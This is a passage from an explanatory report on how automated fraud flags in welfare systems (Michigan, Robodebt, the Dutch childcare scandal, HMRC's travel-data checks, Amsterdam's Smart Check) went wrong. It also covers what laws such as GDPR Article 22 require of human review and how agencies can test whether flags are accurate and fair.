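Investigators did better than the software alone, although the cases referred to them may have been different from the start. Their 44% error rate was still very high for people whose job was to check for fraud. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), published by the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency about halfway through its review of the investigators' cases, gave the main reason. In 72% of the reversals so far, the agency had spread a worker's wages evenly over a quarter. With wages averaged this way, someone who was out of work for six weeks and then found a job would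 appear to have been earning while she claimed benefits, and a human reviewer who relies on the same average will make the same mistake.

A reversal did not always mean that the claim was correct. When a fraud finding was based on averaged wages, the agency reversed it unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which many employers were slow to do. The agency said that, across the whole review, most people whose fraud findings it reversed had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. If so, many of the flags correctly identified an overpayment, and the serious error was to infer intent from it.

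The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. In 2022 Michigan's highest court ruled 4–3 that people could sue the state for damages over violations of due process (the constitutional right to fair procedures) if state law gave them no other remedy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022).

### Averaged income in Australia

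Australia's Robodebt scheme made the same mistake with a whole year's income. The government compared the yearly income people had reported to the tax office with the fortnightly income they had declared while on benefits. If the two did not match and the person could not explain why, it divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight.

Suppose Anna earns A$1,500 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She truthfully declares no income while on benefits. Her average over the year is A$750 a fortnight. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$150 a fortnight, averaging makes it look as if the government overpaid her by A$300 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, that adds up to a debt of A$3,900, though she owes nothing. Averaging gives the right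 answer only when income is steady, which is rarely the case for people who claim benefits for part of a year.

The scheme also shifted work from officials to the people they suspected, who had to find payslips that were sometimes years old. According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, a royal commission concluded that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. But an official who accepted the average would have reached the same result as the computer. The commissioner's preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), identifies the more basic fault of using income averaging "without other evidence".

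The royal commission found that the Robodebt scheme produced inaccurate results and broke social security law's rules for calculating income, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. In 2020 the government reduced every debt based on income averaging to zero. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against more than 400,000 people. The government that later set up the commission says there were more than 500,000 victims.

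### Unexplained scores in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority used risk scores from a machine learning model to choose which childcare benefit applications its staff should check. Amnesty International says the model adapted itself over time "with no meaningful human oversight" and flagged non-Dutch nationals more often. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model had unlawfully used nationality as an indicator.

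Staff looked at the high-scoring applications, but they could not see whether a score reflected an implausible number of childcare hours or the applicant's nationality. They knew only that the software had flagged the family as suspicious, and the face-matching experiments suggest that this alone can influence a reviewer.

The score was only part of the scandal. A parliamentary inquiry reported in 2020 that officials also investigated parents in groups and applied the law so strictly that a small paperwork error could cost a family a whole year's benefit. Some families lost their homes. The harm from a false flag therefore depended heavily on rules unrelated to the software.

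### Travel records and child benefit in Britain

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Most claimants have to live in the UK, but a family might have no contact with HMRC between a child's birth and 16th birthday. To find families who had emigrated, HMRC asked the Home Office to match its claimants against airline data and identify those who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks.

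The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains why HMRC knew that the data could not establish where someone lived. Airlines send passengers' details before departure, so the data include people who never boarded. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions one such family, whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. The match also left out ferry and train journeys, so someone who flew out and came back by ferry appeared not to have returned.

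In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked the payroll tax system for a current UK job, which removed 13% of the matches before HMRC contacted anyone. When the scheme expanded in August 2025, those staff were not available. HMRC moved the payroll check to the end of the process because it thought the check was too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. By October it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants and asked them to prove they lived in the UK. Many, probably most, received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

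A person made every one of these suspension decisions. But after reinstating a simpler payroll check in late October, HMRC cleared 5,327 of the claimants, or 22%, using evidence that was already in its own system when the decisions were made.

By 27 July 2026, HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 flagged claimants as eligible and 9,300 as ineligible, its chief executive told Parliament's Treasury Committee in a letter (Marks, 2026). This means 61% of those flags were wrong. In Northern Ireland, where people often fly out and return by road through Ireland, 744 of 826 flags were wrong (90%).

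Some of the 9,300 may be eligible too, because HMRC ends the benefit of people who do not reply. In January Marks said that the claimants in the remaining open cases had not responded and that HMRC deemed them to have left the country, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*. About 5,700 cases were open at the end of that month, and the number of ineligible claimants rose by 4,600 during February. Failure to reply is much weaker evidence than a record from a foreign school or landlord, but it is better evidence here than it was in Michigan, because a family that has emigrated is less likely to answer a letter sent to its British address.

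HMRC still uses the travel data, which now cover ferries and the Channel Tunnel, but it revised the review process in March 2026. Staff check payroll records first, and claimants have a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments. By 27 July, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650. Almost half of the claimants in the closed enquiries were ineligible, and the rest had been wrongly flagged.

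Marks compares this result favourably with the 39% found ineligible in the first rollout. But excluding the claimants whom the payroll check cleared raises the auditors' figure for that rollout to 49%. Most of the improvement may therefore come from checking payroll records first, and little from better matching. The new figure could also change a great deal as more cases close. In the first rollout, the ineligible share of closed cases rose from 8% at the end of December to 41% two months later.

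### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid these failures before its system, Smart Check, affected anyone. The system scored welfare applications on 15 factors, none of which was explicitly gender or ethnic background, and marked applications above a cut-off score for investigation. An employee then checked each marked application, according to the Dutch government's algorithm register. The city chose a model whose scores people can explain, took outside advice and consulted a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project.

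Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud model on past investigations and tested it on real applications without consequences for the applicants. The results for the original model in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* show how much its apparent fairness depends on the measure used.

| Measure | Dutch citizens | Non-Dutch citizens |
| --- | --- | --- |
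| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but the last shows that a flag was more likely to be wrong for a Dutch applicant. The measures conflict because caseworkers had labelled a larger share of non-Dutch applicants as worth investigating (about 60%, against 47% of Dutch applicants, calculated from these figures). If the labels were fair, no adjustment could make all four measures equal for the two groups. If caseworkers had been too suspicious of non-Dutch applicants, the labels were biased, and so was every figure based on them.

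The city decided to equalise the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, and the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared.

The city then used the adjusted model on all new applications from June to August 2023. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more likely than men. The model was supposed to reduce investigations and increase the share that found something, but investigations increased and the share barely changed. One likely reason is that the cut-off was too low, because more than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. The city shelved the project in November 2023.

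The safeguards worked in one sense, since the city measured the pilot's results and stopped it after three months, whereas Robodebt ran for more than four years. But the tests before the pilot did not predict its results. Other agencies should therefore treat a successful fairness test as a reason to begin a small trial, with a date for deciding whether to continue.

### What the law means by human involvement

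Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, as stopping a family's benefit normally would. The main exceptions are for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. The regulation's preamble mentions fraud monitoring as a purpose for which a law may authorise such decisions.

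An agency cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee approve every computer-generated recommendation. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection regulators, that employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused somebody a loan after a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have no protection, because SCHUFA could say that the bank made the decision, and the bank could say that its employee did.

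The ruling matters for fraud control because caseworkers may nearly always follow the score, even when the decision is formally theirs. But it concerned a score that one company sent to another, so it does not directly settle cases where one office both produces the score and acts on it. A flag that leads only to a quiet check of payroll records may also have too small an effect for Article 22 to apply.

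The UK has since loosened its version of the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 in British law with new articles allowing most automated decisions if the organisation tells the person about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The profiling requirement addresses a problem similar to the one in the SCHUFA ruling, which does not bind British courts.

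The Act does not detail what a reviewer must do. Earlier ICO guidance on AI is more specific. It states that reviewers should weigh the system's recommendation, consider other factors and be able to go against the recommendation.

HMRC told the auditors that staff made each suspension, so it had not used automated decision-making. That may well be correct in law, but staff decided without the payroll records, so their involvement did not protect the 5,327 people whom those records later cleared. This fits Green's warning that human oversight can make a faulty process look acceptable.

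### What a reviewer needs

The cases suggest four practical tests of whether a review is real.

- The reviewer can open the source records. Michigan's investigators needed weekly wages, and HMRC's staff needed payroll data.
- The reviewer can clear the case alone. If clearing a claimant requires a manager's approval and suspending one does not, most reviewers will suspend.
- There is enough time for each case. HMRC opened between 200 and 450 enquiries a week in August 2025 and more than 5,200 in one week in October.
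- Both the system and the reviewer give reasons. The reviewer has to know which facts raised the flag, and the claimant has to know why the reviewer believed them.

An agency can check its reviews of fraud flags by recording how often reviewers clear a flag and how long they take. If three in five flags are wrong and reviewers clear only one in twenty, they are upholding most of the wrong flags without properly checking them.

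### Notice before a payment stops

None of the legal rules on human involvement guarantees claimants a chance to respond before their payments stop. Under the new British articles, for example, a claimant may contest a decision only after it has taken effect. An eligible family then goes without income while it proves its case.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before officials cut off welfare, because an eligible person might have nothing to live on while waiting for a decision. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it did not require such a hearing for disability benefits. Courts now weigh the person's potential loss, the risk of a mistake and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it, and the cost to the government. If 61% of flags are wrong, there is a strong case for hearing from the person before stopping benefits.

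Notices also have to be understandable. A federal judge found that Michigan's forms did not adequately inform people that they were accused of fraud, so even those who read them might not have realised what was at stake. To give fair notice, an agency names the suspected problem and the records behind it, asks for evidence that an ordinary person can find, and sends the notice by more than one route.

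The burden of proof should stay with the agency, even though claimants know more about their own lives. An agency can reasonably ask a mother for a bank statement that shows where she shops, but it is less reasonable to require four kinds of evidence, including letters from a school and a doctor, because she once booked a flight. HMRC now asks for two kinds. If she does not answer repeated letters and calls, an agency may have to suspend payment, but it still has no basis for calling her a fraudster.

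Payments should normally continue during the review. HMRC argued internally that suspending them first protected public funds and prompted claimants to get in touch, according to material obtained for The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. Claimants did get in touch, and HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls. But a month's notice would have cost little. If all 9,300 ineligible claimants had received the 2026–27 rate for two children, £44.95 a week, for one more month, the cost would have been about £1.8 million, or 3% of the £60 million that HMRC says the first rollout saved. HMRC could also have tried to recover that money.

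### Comparing flagged cases with random ones

An agency that investigates only flagged cases cannot tell how much its software helps. Suppose investigators find errors in 400 out of 1,000 flagged claims. If they also checked 1,000 claims chosen at random and found errors in 50, flagged claims would be eight times as likely to contain errors as random ones. If they found errors in 350 of the random claims, the software would be nearly useless. With errors that common, the agency should probably simplify its forms.

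Checking random cases also shows what the software misses and whether it treats groups fairly. The Dutch childcare model learned from its own results, so if it sent investigators mainly to foreign families, they would find errors mainly there, and the pattern would seem to be confirmed. A random sample breaks this loop because every group has the same chance of being checked. In Amsterdam's pilot, the model completely replaced the caseworkers' own selection, so the city could not compare the two methods on the same applications.

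The sample can be fairly small, because errors in benefit claims are much more common than missed cancers in unflagged scans. With 1,000 random claims and an error rate of 5%, the estimate would be accurate to within about 1.4 percentage points. Reviewers should receive the random and flagged cases mixed together and unlabelled, so that the flags don't influence their judgment. Since the people in the random sample have done nothing to attract suspicion, the agency should begin by checking records it already holds and never suspend a payment just because a claim was selected.

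### Speed and recovered money

Agencies have good reasons to want fast, automated checks. A state audit found that Michigan made at least $3.9 billion in improper unemployment payments during the pandemic and will probably never recover most of it, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan doled out $3.9 billion improper unemployment payments, audit says*. HMRC estimates that it loses £270 million a year to fraud and error in child benefit, and no staff could question 6.9 million families individually. Based on its pilot, HMRC expected to save £14 for every £1 spent, compared with the £3 the Treasury usually asks for. The National Audit Office concluded that HMRC should keep trying new approaches despite what went wrong.

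Agencies need the savings, but their predictions of them have been unreliable. HMRC assumed that the travel data would save £128 million in the first year, but its estimate for the first rollout is less than half of that, mainly because it completed fewer enquiries than planned. It has not yet calculated the cost of correcting the problems. In Australia, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme wrote of the "unreality" of the projected savings and listed the costs to set against them, including the class action, the inquiries and the cancelled debts. An agency's estimate should also subtract what eligible people lose in time, debt and distress. HMRC had paid only £3,200 in compensation to 51 people by April 2026, but these payments reflect how many people complained and could prove a loss, so they are a poor measure of how many suffered one.

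Speed matters most when money can't be recovered once it is paid, as when criminals claim unemployment benefits under stolen names. An agency can then justify holding the first payment while it confirms the claimant's identity, but the hold needs a deadline. In December 2022, Michigan's agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations and had made no payments in nearly 80% of them, Michigan Capitol Confidential reports from a state audit. Many of the unpaid claims were probably fraudulent, but any honest claimants among them had in effect lost the benefit without anyone deciding their cases.
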